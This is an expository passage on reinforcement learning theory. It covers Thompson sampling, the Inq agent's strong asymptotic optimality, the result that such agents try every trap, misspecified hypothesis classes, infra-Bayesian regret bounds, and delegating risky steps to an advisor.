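Thompson sampling draws a hypothesis from the agent's current beliefs, instead of tossing coins, and acts on it for one effective horizon. In the earlier example with two machines, the Bayesian agent gave the new machine a 5% chance of being good and never tried it. Thompson sampling draws the hypothesis that the machine is good once in twenty draws on average, and then tries the machine.

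Leike and colleagues' theorem that the expected gap tends to zero also covers the class of all stochastic computable environments. The proof starts from the fact that a Bayesian agent's predictions about its own policy become accurate. For Thompson sampling, that policy includes the best policy of every hypothesis that keeps some probability.

Suppose each hypothesis that matters keeps a probability of at least w. Then the agent draws any one of them twice in a row with probability at least w², and two draws are enough to follow that hypothesis's best policy for a full effective horizon from any step in the first period. If two hypotheses differ by D in their predictions about that policy, they differ by at least w²D in their predictions about the agent's own behavior. So if w = 0.05 and two hypotheses differ by 0.0001 about the agent's own behavior, they differ by at most 0.04 about the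 best policy of any hypothesis that matters.

As these differences tend to zero, so do the errors in predicted value. Let ρ be the hypothesis the agent has drawn, π_ρ and π_μ the best policies under ρ and in the true environment, and η the largest remaining error in predicted value. Then

V∗(h) = V(π_μ, h) ≤ V(π_μ, h; ρ) + η ≤ V(π_ρ, h; ρ) + η ≤ V(π_ρ, h) + 2η.

The middle step holds because π_ρ is the best policy under ρ. The agent follows π_ρ, so its value is close to the best value. This argument holds with probability approaching 1, which gives convergence in mean.

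Thompson sampling is not strongly asymptotically optimal. Leike and colleagues show this with an agent that can earn 0.5 per step by staying where it is, or take two steps down a side path. Under hypothesis k, the end of the path gives a higher reward from step k on, but in the true environment it never does. A failed trip refutes every hypothesis whose step k has passed, but other hypotheses reach their step k later, so the agent goes down the path infinitely often. After the first step it should turn back, but it continues because it is committed to the hypothesis it drew. For γ = 0.9, the agent's value at that point is 0.45 below the optimal value. Such trips become rarer, so the expected gap still tends to zero.

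The exploration can also lose a lot of reward. For example, an agent might face 101 levers. The first always gives 0.99, one of the other 100 gives 1, and the rest give nothing. An agent that always pulls the first lever loses one unit of reward in 100 steps. Leike and colleagues calculate that Thompson sampling tries half of the other levers on average before it finds the best one, so it loses about 50. It would need roughly another 5,000 steps to make up the difference.

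### Exploring without committing

The agent in the up-and-down example could avoid both the impossibility proof and the weakness of Thompson sampling by making a new random choice at every step. For example, it could go down with probability t^(−1/3) at step t and up otherwise. Its value is an average over choices it has not yet made, so in the first environment its gap is at most 5 × t^(−1/3), which tends to zero.

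The chance of three downs in a row starting at step t is about 1/t. These chances add up to infinity, so with probability 1 the agent makes infinitely many such runs. On average, about 14 of them start in the first million steps. Whatever the value of T, the agent will eventually unlock the higher reward if it exists, and can then switch to going down.

In the first environment, this agent makes no ε-errors after step 125,000 for ε = 0.1, although it goes down about 15,000 times in its first million steps and never stops completely. In an earlier example, a single lost reward counted as seven errors because the agent was certain to lose it. But a loss that is improbable until it happens may not count as an error at all.

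A fixed schedule like this one still fails in other environments. If four downs in a row unlock the reward, the chances of such a run add up to a finite number, so the agent may never make one after step T. A slower schedule would fix that, but Cohen and colleagues point out that however slowly the probability falls, some opportunities may be so rare that the agent misses them.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, solve this by making exploration depend on how much there is to learn. Their agent, Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner (Inq), normally takes the action with the highest expected value under its current beliefs. For every length m, it also looks for the m-step plan that it expects to change its beliefs the most. They call this plan an expedition, and measure the change in beliefs by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a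 standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. At each step, Inq follows an expedition with probability

min( 1/(m²(m+1)), η × expected information gain ),

where η is now a constant that the designer chooses. Inq may also continue an expedition that it could have started a few steps ago, but it decides afresh at each step. For three-step expeditions the upper limit is 1/36, so the chance of choosing the same one at all three steps is at most 1 in 46,656.

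In the example with two machines, a trial of the new machine reveals whether it is good or bad, and the expected information gain is 0.05 × ln 20 + 0.95 × ln(1/0.95) ≈ 0.2. With η = 1, Inq therefore tries the machine with a probability of at least 20% per step. If the machine is bad, Inq has nothing left to learn and stops exploring.

The proof relies on Inq being able to learn only a finite amount. Its initial beliefs must have finite entropy, and its expected total information gain is at most that entropy, which is 10 bits for 1,024 equally probable hypotheses. Suppose the probability of some m-step expedition exceeded a constant c infinitely often. Each time, the expected information gain from the expedition would be at least c/η, and Inq would complete it with a probability of at least about cᵐ. Inq's expected total information gain would then be infinite, which contradicts the bound.

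So the probability of exploring tends to zero, which means that even the most informative expeditions would yield almost no new information. Inq's predictions become accurate for every plan of a given length, not only for its own behavior. Its value then approaches the best value by the same chain of inequalities as for Thompson sampling, but with probability 1. Inq is therefore strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments, including stochastic ones.

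### How Inq compares in practice

Cohen, Catt and Hutter tested an approximate version of Inq in square grids where one cell gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. They compared it with Thompson sampling and BayesExp, an agent that explores in bursts whenever the expected information gain exceeds a falling threshold. All agents used γ = 0.99 and planned six steps ahead, and the results are averages over 50 runs.

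The three agents performed about equally well in a 10 × 10 grid, but Inq and BayesExp did better than Thompson sampling in a 20 × 20 grid. The researchers think this is because Thompson sampling often draws a hypothesis that places the reward more than six steps away. It then can't plan a route and moves at random, whereas the other two always have a reason to visit new cells.

This is evidence that information gain is useful for exploring a grid, but it hardly tests the theorem, because good exploration in a grid only means visiting new cells and these grids contained no traps.

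### Why the two theorems do not conflict

The 2011 theorem rules out strong asymptotic optimality for geometric discounting, and the 2019 theorem establishes it for geometric discounting in a larger class of environments. Both can hold because Inq chooses at random. The 2011 proof relies on a step T after which the agent never chooses down many times in a row, and a randomized agent may have no such step.

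Writing down all of Inq's random choices in advance would turn it into a deterministic policy that takes exactly the same actions and earns exactly the same rewards. By the 2011 theorem, that policy is not strongly asymptotically optimal. The definition scores the two differently because coming expeditions are treated as certain when calculating the deterministic policy's value at each step, but as very unlikely when calculating Inq's.

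Cohen and colleagues (2019) also assume that the agent has a bounded horizon: for any tolerance, some fixed number of steps covers all but that fraction of the weight, whatever the agent's age. This assumption excludes cases like part 3 of the 2011 theorem, where the horizon grows with the agent's age. It does not explain the conflict with part 1, which also covers bounded horizons. Inq's predictions become accurate for any fixed number of steps ahead, but perhaps not for a number that keeps growing. Cohen and colleagues suspected that no agent with an unbounded horizon could be strongly asymptotically optimal in this class.

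Thompson sampling converges in mean, which allows large gaps infinitely often as long as their probability tends to zero, so the failed trips down the side path are compatible with this guarantee. A deterministic policy in a deterministic environment has only one possible history, which makes convergence in mean the same as strong asymptotic optimality. Thompson sampling therefore also needs randomness to avoid the limit set by the 2011 theorem.

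| Agent | Guarantee | Condition on the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Random bursts | Weak, in deterministic environments | Geometric discounting |
| Thompson sampling | In mean | None |
| Inq | Strong | Bounded |

Cohen and colleagues note that a simple change to the argument in part 2 shows that no computable policy, even a randomized one, is strongly asymptotically optimal in the full class. For instance, the environment could reward whichever action the policy is less likely to take, so the agent would get at most about half of the available reward.

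### Trying everything

In the earlier lever example, an agent could satisfy its guarantee either by destroying its prospects or by leaving the lever alone. In the class of all computable environments, the second option is not always available. Cohen and colleagues proved in 2020 that, under one assumption about the true environment, an asymptotically optimal agent ends up "destroyed" or "incapacitated" with probability 1.

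The theorem applies to any event, meaning any set of possible infinite histories. It does not define destruction, so the reader can choose the event that best matches the idea, such as all later rewards being 0 or the agent's actions no longer affecting anything.

An event is accessible infinitely often if there are

- a situation that a program can recognize from the history, and that comes up infinitely often,
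- a computable policy, and
- a number of steps k and a probability p > 0,

such that following the policy for k steps from that situation causes the event with a probability above p. Otherwise, the event becomes inaccessible. Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated if its own destruction becomes inaccessible. They argue that this would be a great loss of ability for a person or an autopilot, though not for a chess program.

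The No Heaven assumption is that the agent's value does not keep coming arbitrarily close to the highest possible value, which is 10 for γ = 0.9. Under this assumption, by the paper's Theorem 1, if the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, any event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1.

The earlier example of the lever that ends all reward shows why. Suppose the best door gives 0.9 per step and the agent has found it, so its value is 9. Another computable environment is identical except that pulling the lever gives a reward of 1 per step forever. The agent can rule out this environment only by pulling the lever. If this environment is the true one and the agent never pulls the lever, the agent's value stays 1 below the best value forever. So a strongly asymptotically optimal agent must pull the lever at some point, however improbable it considers the reward.

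If the agent survives the first pull, the class contains another environment in which the second pull gives the reward, and so on for every number n. Cohen and colleagues extend this to procedures of any length. Suppose that a recognizable situation comes up infinitely often, but the agent completes m steps of some computable policy from that situation only n − 1 times. Consider the environment that gives the maximum reward forever after the n-th time.

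Whenever the agent is one action away from completing the policy for the n-th time, the best value in that environment is 10. By the No Heaven assumption, the agent's value stays below 10 by some margin. If the agent reached this point infinitely often without taking the last action, its value would fall short of the best value by that margin each time.

For m = 1, the agent is one action away from completing the policy every time the situation comes up, so it cannot stop after n − 1 times. For longer policies, the result follows by induction. If the agent completes the first m − 1 steps infinitely often, it is one action away infinitely often, so it must also complete the m-th step infinitely often. Cohen and colleagues call this the Try Everything lemma.

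If destruction is accessible infinitely often, the agent follows the dangerous policy infinitely often, and each time it survives with a probability below 1 − p. Its chance of surviving every attempt is therefore zero, which proves the theorem. With p = 1%, for example, its chance of surviving is at most about 37% over a hundred attempts and about 0.004% over a thousand.

A weakly asymptotically optimal agent can ignore the lever unless the dangerous situation comes up on a share of steps that doesn't shrink to zero. For example, if the agent can reach the lever only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, it can ignore the lever and still be weakly optimal, because the share of steps affected by the resulting errors shrinks to zero. A strongly optimal agent can't ignore the lever even when the chances to reach it are this rare.

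Cohen and colleagues say that Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling all satisfy the Try Everything lemma, even without the No Heaven assumption. They describe Thompson sampling as weakly asymptotically optimal, which Leike and colleagues had left open. Leike and colleagues had warned in 2016 that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap in case it contains "hidden treasure".

### How much the theorem assumes

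No Heaven is a mild assumption in most environments. It allows the agent to get the maximum reward infinitely often. For example, it still holds if the agent gets a reward of 1 at every step except every hundredth, when it gets 0, because the agent's value never exceeds about 9.99997. The assumption fails if the agent gets the maximum reward at every step from some point on, or if lower rewards become rarer and rarer.

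The theorem does not apply to the original example with ten doors, where the right door gives a reward of 1 at every step. An agent behind that door has nothing better to look for and may stop exploring. If the door gave 0.99 instead, the theorem would apply. A designer could in principle exploit this by giving the agent the maximum reward forever, but Cohen and colleagues remark that this would basically freeze the agent's policy.

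The conclusion is weaker than the word "incapacitated" suggests. An agent that has permanently locked the lever away counts as incapacitated with respect to that lever, even if it can do everything else. Destruction also becomes inaccessible, by the paper's definition, if the danger shrinks fast enough. If the n-th attempt is fatal with probability 1/n², starting at n = 2, no fixed p works, and the agent survives every attempt with probability 1/2. The theorem also gives no time limit, so an agent could do well for any length of time first.

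In a small experiment, destruction came soon enough to matter. Cohen and colleagues put the three agents in a 10 × 10 grid where each cell had a 20% chance of being a trap that gives a reward of −30 at every later step. The agents initially gave every cell a one in four chance of being a trap, and they still explored until they fell into one. (An agent that left its exploration to a mentor did better.)

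### What carries over to a finite list

The Try Everything lemma requires a different environment for every n, in which the n-th attempt is the one that earns the reward, and a finite list can't contain them all. In a deterministic class, the optimistic agent eventually stops deleting hypotheses and acts optimally from then on without further exploration. The 2011 proof also fails for a finite list, because it requires an environment that unlocks after step T for every T.

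Repeated danger is therefore less serious when the list of hypotheses is finite. If each pull of a lever has a 1% chance of killing the agent, and no hypothesis predicts any benefit after the fifth pull, the agent can stop after five and has a 95% chance of surviving. If the list includes every computable environment, the agent can never stop, because some hypothesis always predicts a benefit from further pulls.

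But a single attempt can destroy the agent, and that part of the argument needs only two hypotheses. Suppose one of the ten doors hides a reward of 0.9, and the lever either ends all reward or gives 1 forever. This makes 20 hypotheses, and each one in which the lever is fatal has a counterpart that differs only about the lever. If the lever is good, an agent that never pulls it stays at least 1 below the best value at every step, so it has no finite-error bound for any ε below 1.

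Every agent with such a bound for this list must therefore pull the lever, including in the ten environments where pulling it ends all reward. With only the original ten hypotheses, all of which predict that the lever is fatal, an agent can have a finite-error bound and never pull it. A designer can protect the agent by leaving the hypotheses with a good lever off the list. But if one of those hypotheses is true, the list doesn't contain the real environment, and the guarantee doesn't apply.

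## When the true environment is not among the hypotheses

Nearly every guarantee so far assumes that the agent's set of hypotheses contains the true environment μ. The proofs use this assumption in only a few steps, and those steps show what can go wrong when it is false.

### Where the proofs use the assumption

In a deterministic environment, the hypothesis that the optimistic agent chooses predicts a value of at least V∗(hₜ) because the true environment μ is among the agent's options. The proofs of eventual optimality and of the finite-error bound both rely on this. They also require that some hypothesis is never eliminated, and only μ is certain to remain.

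If μ is not among the hypotheses but at least one hypothesis is never eliminated, the agent eventually performs as well as its remaining hypotheses predict is possible, which may be far below V∗(hₜ).

Sunehag and Hutter note that the list doesn't have to contain μ as long as it contains a hypothesis that is optimistic relative to μ, meaning one whose best value is at least V∗(hₜ).

When the true environment μ is among the hypotheses, Doob's inequality shows that the likelihood rule for stochastic environments probably keeps it, and the merging theorem shows that every other hypothesis the rule keeps ends up predicting nearly what μ predicts. Without μ, the rule only compares false hypotheses with each other, so it can keep a poor one because the others fit even worse. MERL's proof requires the true value to lie between the two most extreme predictions. If μ is missing, both predictions can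 be too low, and MERL stops testing once the remaining hypotheses agree.

### When nothing contradicts the agent

Suppose an agent can go left or right at every step. Going left gives a reward of 0.6 and going right gives 1, but under all ten of its hypotheses, going right gives 0. The hypotheses differ only in the color of a light that comes on when the agent goes right.

The agent always goes left, receives 0.6 as predicted, and so never deletes a hypothesis. With γ = 0.9, its value is 6 at every step and the best value is 10, so every step is an ε-error for any ε below 4. If μ were among the hypotheses, the agent could make at most 414 errors at ε = 0.1. Here it makes errors forever, and over 1,000 steps it earns 600 units of reward when it could have earned 1,000.

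A Bayesian agent and Thompson sampling would also go left forever, whatever weights they gave these hypotheses. Inq would eventually go right to observe the light. But it would then receive a reward to which all its hypotheses give probability zero, and its posterior under Bayes' rule would be undefined.

Adding a false hypothesis can solve the problem. If the added hypothesis predicts a reward of 1 for going right and 0.3 for going left, the optimistic agent goes right and acts optimally from then on, though it never learns that left gives 0.6. But if the hypothesis predicts 0.9 for going right, the agent goes right once, receives 1, and has to delete all its hypotheses.

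### When the list runs out

Sunehag and Hutter's algorithm for deterministic environments stops when its list of hypotheses is empty. It doesn't specify what to do after that, so the designer has to add a fallback.

For example, suppose one machine pays 0.1 at every step, and another pays 1 on every k-th pull and 0 otherwise. The agent's three hypotheses are that k is 2, 3 or 4, but the true value is 5. The optimistic agent pulls the second machine, and the second, third and fourth pulls each refute one hypothesis by paying 0. No hypotheses remain, although the next pull would pay 1. If the agent then falls back on the first machine forever, its value is 1 from then on, while continuing with the second machine would be worth about 2.44. Every later step is an error for any ε below 1.44.

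The likelihood rule can also delete every hypothesis. Suppose a machine pays half of the time, but the agent's only hypotheses say that it pays with probability 0.8 or 0.2. Each payout makes the first hypothesis four times as likely relative to the second, and each failure does the reverse. With z = 0.01, the agent deletes the first hypothesis once there have been four more failures than payouts, and the second once there have been four more payouts than failures. The difference between the two counts is a fair random walk, which reaches both thresholds with probability 1, so the agent eventually deletes both hypotheses.

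An empty list at least tells the agent that its assumptions were wrong. In the example with the light, it gets no such warning.

### Learning a class well is not enough

An agent that does well in every environment on a broad list can still do badly in others. The post *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives an example. An agent has two actions, one of which always gives 1 less reward than the other. All its hypotheses say that the observations are independent random draws of 0 or 1. The agent takes the worse action as long as the observations alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, and switches permanently to the better action when the pattern breaks.

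If the observations are tosses of a fair coin, the agent takes the worse action twice on average (1 + ½ + ¼ + …). For any other probability of heads, the average is at most about 2.2, so the agent has very low regret under every hypothesis. If the observations alternate forever, however, it always takes the worse action.

The post concedes that this agent is contrived. Adding the alternating sequence to the list would fix this case, but other regular sequences would still be missing, and the agent could fail in the same way on one of them even with a regret bound on the class.

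### Adding hypotheses over time

Sunehag and Hutter's remedy, first published in 2013, is to let the list grow. The designer arranges an infinite sequence of hypotheses that contains μ. The agent starts with a few of them on its list and adds the others one at a time.

The agent decides when to add a hypothesis by counting disagreements. A disagreement, which Sunehag and Hutter call a point of ε-inconfidence, is a step at which two hypotheses on the working list differ by more than ε in the value they give to the plan the agent is about to follow. The designer chooses a budget N(t) that grows without limit, and the agent adds the next hypothesis whenever the number of disagreements so far is below N(t). This rule is meant to make the agent resolve its existing disagreements before it takes on new ones.

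They state their results for γ = 0, where only the next reward matters. For a deterministic environment and ε = 0, Theorem 45 says that at every step t,

errors so far ≤ disagreements so far + C,

where C is the number of steps before μ enters the working list.

At any step after μ has entered, the optimistic agent picks the action for which some working hypothesis predicts the highest reward. This predicted reward is at least the best reward available in μ. If there is no disagreement, all the working hypotheses predict this reward for the action. Since μ is one of them, the prediction is correct and the step is not an error. Errors after C can therefore occur only at disagreements.

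The proof must also show that μ eventually enters the working list. At a disagreement, two hypotheses predict different rewards for the action the agent takes, so at least one of them is proved wrong. A finite working list can therefore produce only finitely many disagreements. If the agent stopped adding hypotheses, the count would stop rising, the budget would exceed it, and the agent would have to add another. So every hypothesis in the sequence, including μ, eventually enters the list.

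In the example with the light, suppose the true environment μ is the 1,000th hypothesis and all the earlier ones predict a reward of 0 for going right. They all predict 0.6 for going left, so there are no disagreements and the agent adds a hypothesis at every step. It goes left about 1,000 times before μ is added. Then it goes right, deletes the hypotheses that predicted 0 for going right, and has no reason to go left again.

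When γ is above 0, a new hypothesis can also change the agent's plan, which lowers the agent's value in the steps before the change. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, each hypothesis that enters after μ can then add up to 2 × 46 = 92 errors.

### A delay of unknown length

The constant C is finite for every environment in the sequence, but no single number bounds it for all of them, because some hypotheses enter arbitrarily late. Theorem 45 therefore does not give a finite-error bound like the one for a fixed list.

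The agent cannot tell from experience whether the delay is over, either. While it goes left and receives 0.6, its history is the same whether right gives a reward of 0, in which case μ may already be on the list, or right gives a reward of 1 and μ is the millionth hypothesis to be added. Sunehag and Hutter remark that an agent could stop adding hypotheses if it knew it had found the true environment, but that it typically cannot know this. The agent therefore has to keep adding them, and each new one can cause another error, so the number of errors may grow forever.

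Sunehag and Hutter consider a stricter rule, under which the agent also waits if it has already added more hypotheses than a budget N(t). The number of disagreements then stays below N(t). If N(t)/t → 0, the share of steps with errors tends to zero, and the agent is weakly asymptotically optimal. But a slower-growing budget also makes the agent wait longer before adding μ. The table shows this for three budgets, with μ as the 1,000th hypothesis in the sequence.

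| Budget N(t) | Step at which μ enters, roughly | Limit on disagreements in the first billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| t/100 | 100,000 | 10 million |
| √t | 1 million | 31,600 |
| log₂ t | 10³⁰¹ | 30 |

With the budget log₂ t, the agent makes very few errors after μ enters, but in practice it would never reach that step. With t/100, μ enters soonest, but the agent can keep making errors on up to 1% of all steps forever. The best choice depends on where μ is in the sequence, which the designer doesn't know.

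### Why the stochastic version has no rate

Theorem 46 gives the same inequality for stochastic environments, with probability 1 and for any ε above 0. Its agent never deletes a hypothesis, so the theorem needs stronger assumptions. Every hypothesis must meet the merging theorem's condition on events of probability zero, and after every history, some hypothesis in the sequence must be optimistic relative to μ.

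Individual false hypotheses often violate the first assumption, but Bayesian mixtures that give μ positive weight satisfy it, and Sunehag and Hutter have such mixtures in mind. C now also includes the time until the working list always contains an optimistic hypothesis and its predictions are close enough to the truth.

In the deterministic case, every disagreement refutes at least one hypothesis. Here, a new hypothesis may disagree with the others for a long time before their predictions merge, and the merging theorem doesn't limit how long. The agent might go a million steps without a disagreement, add one hypothesis, and then have disagreements for the next ten million. Sunehag and Hutter therefore cannot choose a budget that guarantees a vanishing share of errors. They suggest deleting one of any two hypotheses that have disagreed a fixed number of times. This would limit the disagreements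 that each new hypothesis can cause, but they leave the analysis to future work.

### Hypotheses that leave things open

A growing list still has to contain the true environment somewhere. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, give a reason why it may not. Suppose Alice and Bob play a game repeatedly, and each has a list of strategies the other might use. A strategy that does well against everything on such a list need not be on the list. If Alice learns by a strategy on the list, Bob may need one that isn't, and then none of Alice's hypotheses describes him.

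Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and co-authors have developed since 2020, uses hypotheses that only partly describe the environment. For each action a, a hypothesis H gives a set H(a) of probability distributions over outcomes, instead of a single distribution. The outcome may follow any distribution in the set, and the distribution may change from step to step, even in response to what the agent has done. H is true if the outcome's distribution is in H(a) whenever the agent takes an action a.

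The agent judges an action by its worst case. The guaranteed value of H is

G(H) = max over a of min over P in H(a) of E[ reward under P ],

and the regret after T steps is

R(T) = T × G(H) − E[ r₁ + … + r_T ].

Under a typical guarantee, R(T) is at most of order √T for every H in the class and every environment consistent with H. In the long run, the agent's average reward per step is then at least about G(H).

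In the example with the light, one such hypothesis is "left pays 0.6 and right pays at least 0.9". It is true when right pays 1, whereas the exact hypothesis that right pays 0.9 was refuted immediately. An agent with low regret must then earn at least about 0.9 per step. Several hypotheses can be true at once, and *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) points out that the agent's average reward will match or exceed the highest value that any of them guarantees.

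Suppose the only true hypothesis is "left gives a reward of 0.6 and right gives a reward between 0 and 1". The guaranteed value is then 0.6, so an agent that always goes left has no regret relative to that value, even if right actually gives 1 and the agent misses out on 0.4 of reward at every step. The truth-in-class assumption is weaker here, but some hypothesis on the list must still be true. The hypothesis "anything can happen" is always true, but its guaranteed value is 0. In general, less specific hypotheses are safer to assume but guarantee less reward.

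Agnostic learning instead assumes nothing about the environment and compares the agent with the best policy in a given set. Kosoy and Pathak note that the regret grows as the square root of the number of policies, which makes the guarantee useless for large sets. Appel and Kosoy mention regret bounds with an extra term proportional to both time and the distance between the environment and the agent's models. These bounds usually need a model that is accurate in every state, but realistic approximations are often inaccurate in some states.

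### Regret bounds since 2024

In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) proved regret bounds of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, for problems where linear equations define the sets of distributions. One example is a city that sets its traffic lights every day. The average number of leisure trips is constant but unknown, and the split between the beach and the cinema varies unpredictably with the weather, the films and the lights. Each hypothesis specifies the average number of trips and leaves the split open. The agent learns this average and approaches the best result it can guarantee for the worst possible split.

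Appel and Kosoy extended the theory to more general classes. Their method for estimating the environment resembles a betting market in which each hypothesis has wealth and bets against the agent's current estimate. If the estimate were often far from a true hypothesis, that hypothesis would keep winning bets. But with N hypotheses, it starts with 1/(2N) of the total wealth, so its wealth can grow at most 2N-fold. With probability 1 − δ, this limits the total estimation error to ln(2N/δ), which is about 10.6 for 1,000 hypotheses and δ = 0.05. The regret also depends on a second quantity, which measures how much reward the agent must give up to tell the hypotheses apart.

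They also proved a bound for robust Markov decision processes, in which each action in each state leads to a set of possible distributions over the next state and reward. For S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps, the regret is of the order of

H√(S³AT),

apart from logarithms. For ten states, four actions and episodes of ten steps, this is about 0.63 per episode after a million episodes and 0.063 after a hundred million, compared with a guaranteed value of at most 1 per episode. The algorithm would take too long to run on problems of realistic size.

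Kosoy and Pathak found a class of linear problems in which an algorithm with regret of order √T runs in polynomial time, and showed that several slightly more general classes are NP-hard. A simpler algorithm in the same paper closely resembles the optimistic agent. It keeps a region of outcomes that its data support, and picks the action whose worst outcome in that region is best. The region starts small and grows only when observations fall outside it, so these worst outcomes are at first too favorable. The algorithm is thus optimistic about which hypothesis is true and pessimistic about what the environment will do under it. It repeats each action n times to average out the noise, which gives a regret of about n + T/√n. For a million steps, n = 10,000 makes both terms 10,000.

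Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built what they call the first proof-of-concept infra-Bayesian agent (*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, 2026). It had lower worst-case regret than standard agents, but it handles only problems without states, where an action cannot change the agent's later situation.

### What the worst case leaves out

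*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* calls the currently provable guarantees for such agents "pretty weak", though better than the classical ones. It includes a story about an agent that knows a hot stove burns but touches it anyway when unexpectedly good things happen to it.

An example shows how low regret allows this. Suppose the agent gets 0.5 at each step for not touching the stove, plus anything from 0 to 0.5 depending on the weather, which its hypothesis does not predict. The hypothesis therefore guarantees only 0.5 per step. An agent that touches the stove for as long as the weather has been perfect, and never again after that, gets 0.5 per step from perfect weather alone, which equals the guaranteed value. The first time the weather is imperfect, it loses at most 0.5, and then it stops touching the stove. Its regret never exceeds 0.5, yet if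 the weather stays perfect, it burns its hand at every step and gets half of the available reward.

More hypotheses could rule out this agent. If the list also includes "the weather always adds at least x" for many values of x, perfect weather raises the guaranteed value to nearly 1. But real weather varies, so the hypotheses would have to be about averages over some period, and the post's author sees no good way to choose that period. Ever longer runs of good and bad weather would refute every hypothesis with a fixed period, and the agent would need much of its life to test a hypothesis about its whole lifetime.

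A partial hypothesis can protect an agent even in environments that none of its hypotheses describes exactly. Take a sequence with a 0 at every position divisible by a square above 1, such as 4, 9 or 25, and a 1 everywhere else. The agent loses 2 units at each 1, and 1 unit whenever it takes the worse of its two actions. The hypothesis "positions divisible by 4 or 9 have a 0, and the others can have anything" is true of this sequence. Under it, an agent that always takes the better action loses at most 2 × ⅔ ≈ 1.33 units per step on average. About 61% of the positions in the sequence have a 1, so an agent that takes the worse action whenever it sees this pattern loses an average of 1.22 + 1 = 2.22. Its regret under the hypothesis therefore grows in proportion to time, so an agent with low regret cannot behave this way.

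Traps remain as much of a problem as before, because an ordinary environment is a partial hypothesis with one distribution in each set. The heaven and hell class is therefore still not learnable. The regret bounds above avoid the problem because the same options are available at every step or because each episode starts afresh. The post also cites a result of Kosoy's for environments with lasting, partly hidden states, which requires that the agent can get from any state to any other, whatever the environment does within the limits of the hypothesis. A hypothesis that allows a door to lock permanently at any moment does not meet this requirement, even if the door never locks.

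One could replace the two heaven and hell hypotheses with a single partial hypothesis, under which either action may lead to either place. This hypothesis is certainly true, and no agent has any regret under it, but only because its guaranteed value is 0, which even an agent that ends up in hell attains.

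## Caution and outside help as repairs

A designer who doesn't want the agent to gamble everything can make it refuse dangerous actions or give it someone to ask. The earlier gamble, with a higher payoff for the button, is a convenient test of both repairs. The machine still gives 0.8 per step, but the button now gives 1 per step forever under one hypothesis and 0 forever under the other. With γ = 0.9, the machine has a value of 8 and a good button has a value of 10, so the optimistic agent presses the button at once.

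### Ruling out dangerous actions

Sunehag and Hutter suggest an agent that first removes every action that would lead to disaster under at least one of its hypotheses, then makes the optimistic choice among the remaining actions. The error bounds still hold, but they apply to the environments with those actions removed.

This agent never presses the button and earns 800 units of reward per thousand steps. If the button is fatal, no agent could do better. If it is good, the agent gives up 200 units per thousand steps. Its value is then 2 below the best value at every step, but this isn't an error under the bound because pressing is no longer one of the options. The agent also never learns whether the button is fatal or good, since it could only find out by pressing it.

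In the heaven and hell example, each action is disastrous under one of the two hypotheses, so the filter removes both actions. Sunehag and Hutter say that the agent would then have to consider both actions again, which leaves it guessing as before.

A single hypothesis, however improbable, is enough to rule out an action for a cautious agent, just as a single one is enough to lead an optimistic agent to try an action. A longer list of hypotheses therefore leaves fewer actions. If the list contains every computable environment, then after any history each action is fatal in at least one of them, so the cautious agent has no actions left.

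The filter can also let the agent enter a situation with no safe way out. Suppose an action counts as disastrous under a hypothesis if the best achievable value after it is below 1. A machine gives a reward of 0.5 per step, and a one-way door next to it leads to a room with the two actions from heaven and hell. Going through the door takes one step without reward. Under either hypothesis, an agent that knew which action to take would get a value of 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the door passes the filter. The optimist prefers 9 to the machine's 5 and goes in. Inside, each action is fatal under one hypothesis, and the agent can't go back. To prevent this, the filter would have to look for one plan that is safe under all hypotheses, instead of checking that each hypothesis has a safe plan.

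Caution alone does not let an agent distinguish a good button from a fatal one. Someone who knows which is which can tell the agent, so it doesn't have to press one to find out.

### Delegating to an advisor

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) proves a regret bound for environments with traps by letting the agent delegate individual steps to an advisor. The advisor then picks the action, and the agent sees the action and its result. The environment is a Markov decision process with finitely many states. The agent has N hypotheses, each describing how the environment works and how the advisor behaves in it.

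The advisor must meet two conditions in every state:

- It never takes an action that lowers the best achievable long-run value, meaning the rescaled value as γ approaches 1.
- It takes some action that is optimal for every large enough γ with a probability above a fixed number p.

The first condition allows an action that loses 50 units of reward once, but not one that permanently lowers the best possible average reward from 1 to 0.99. As long as the advisor does no lasting damage, it can be quite poor. If p is 0.1, it may waste nine steps out of ten.

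The algorithm works in periods of d steps:

1. At the start of a period, draw a hypothesis according to the current beliefs, as in Thompson sampling, and plan to follow its best policy.
2. Before each action, check whether the advisor might take that action in this state under every remaining hypothesis. If so, take it. If not, delegate the step.
3. Update the beliefs using the new state and, after a delegation, the advisor's action.
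4. Discard any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η.

If the agent discards the hypothesis it is following, it spends the rest of the period taking actions that pass the check in step 2, and it delegates when no action passes.

The check works because the advisor never does lasting damage, so any action it might take under a given hypothesis is safe if that hypothesis is true. An action that passes the check for every remaining hypothesis is therefore safe as long as the true hypothesis is among them.

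Suppose the advisor knows whether the button is good, presses a good one with probability 0.1 at each delegated step, and never presses a fatal one. The agent starts with equal beliefs and η = 0.01. Whenever it draws the good hypothesis, it would press, but it delegates instead because the advisor would never press if the other hypothesis were true. If the advisor presses, that refutes the fatal hypothesis, and the agent can get the higher reward, unlike the filter. If the advisor has not pressed after 44 delegated steps, the probability that the button is good has fallen below 1%, so the agent drops that hypothesis and stays with the machine.

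### Why few delegations are enough

The agent delegates when the hypothesis it drew gives the advisor a probability above p of taking the planned action, and at least one other hypothesis gives a probability of zero. Both hypotheses have a probability of at least η, since the agent discards any that fall below it. Observing the advisor's choice therefore gives the agent, on average, information of at least the order of ηp. The agent begins with only ln N units of uncertainty, so if p is below one divided by the number of actions, the expected number of delegations is at most of the order of ln N/(ηp). The proof that Inq stops exploring uses a similar bound on the total information the agent can gain.

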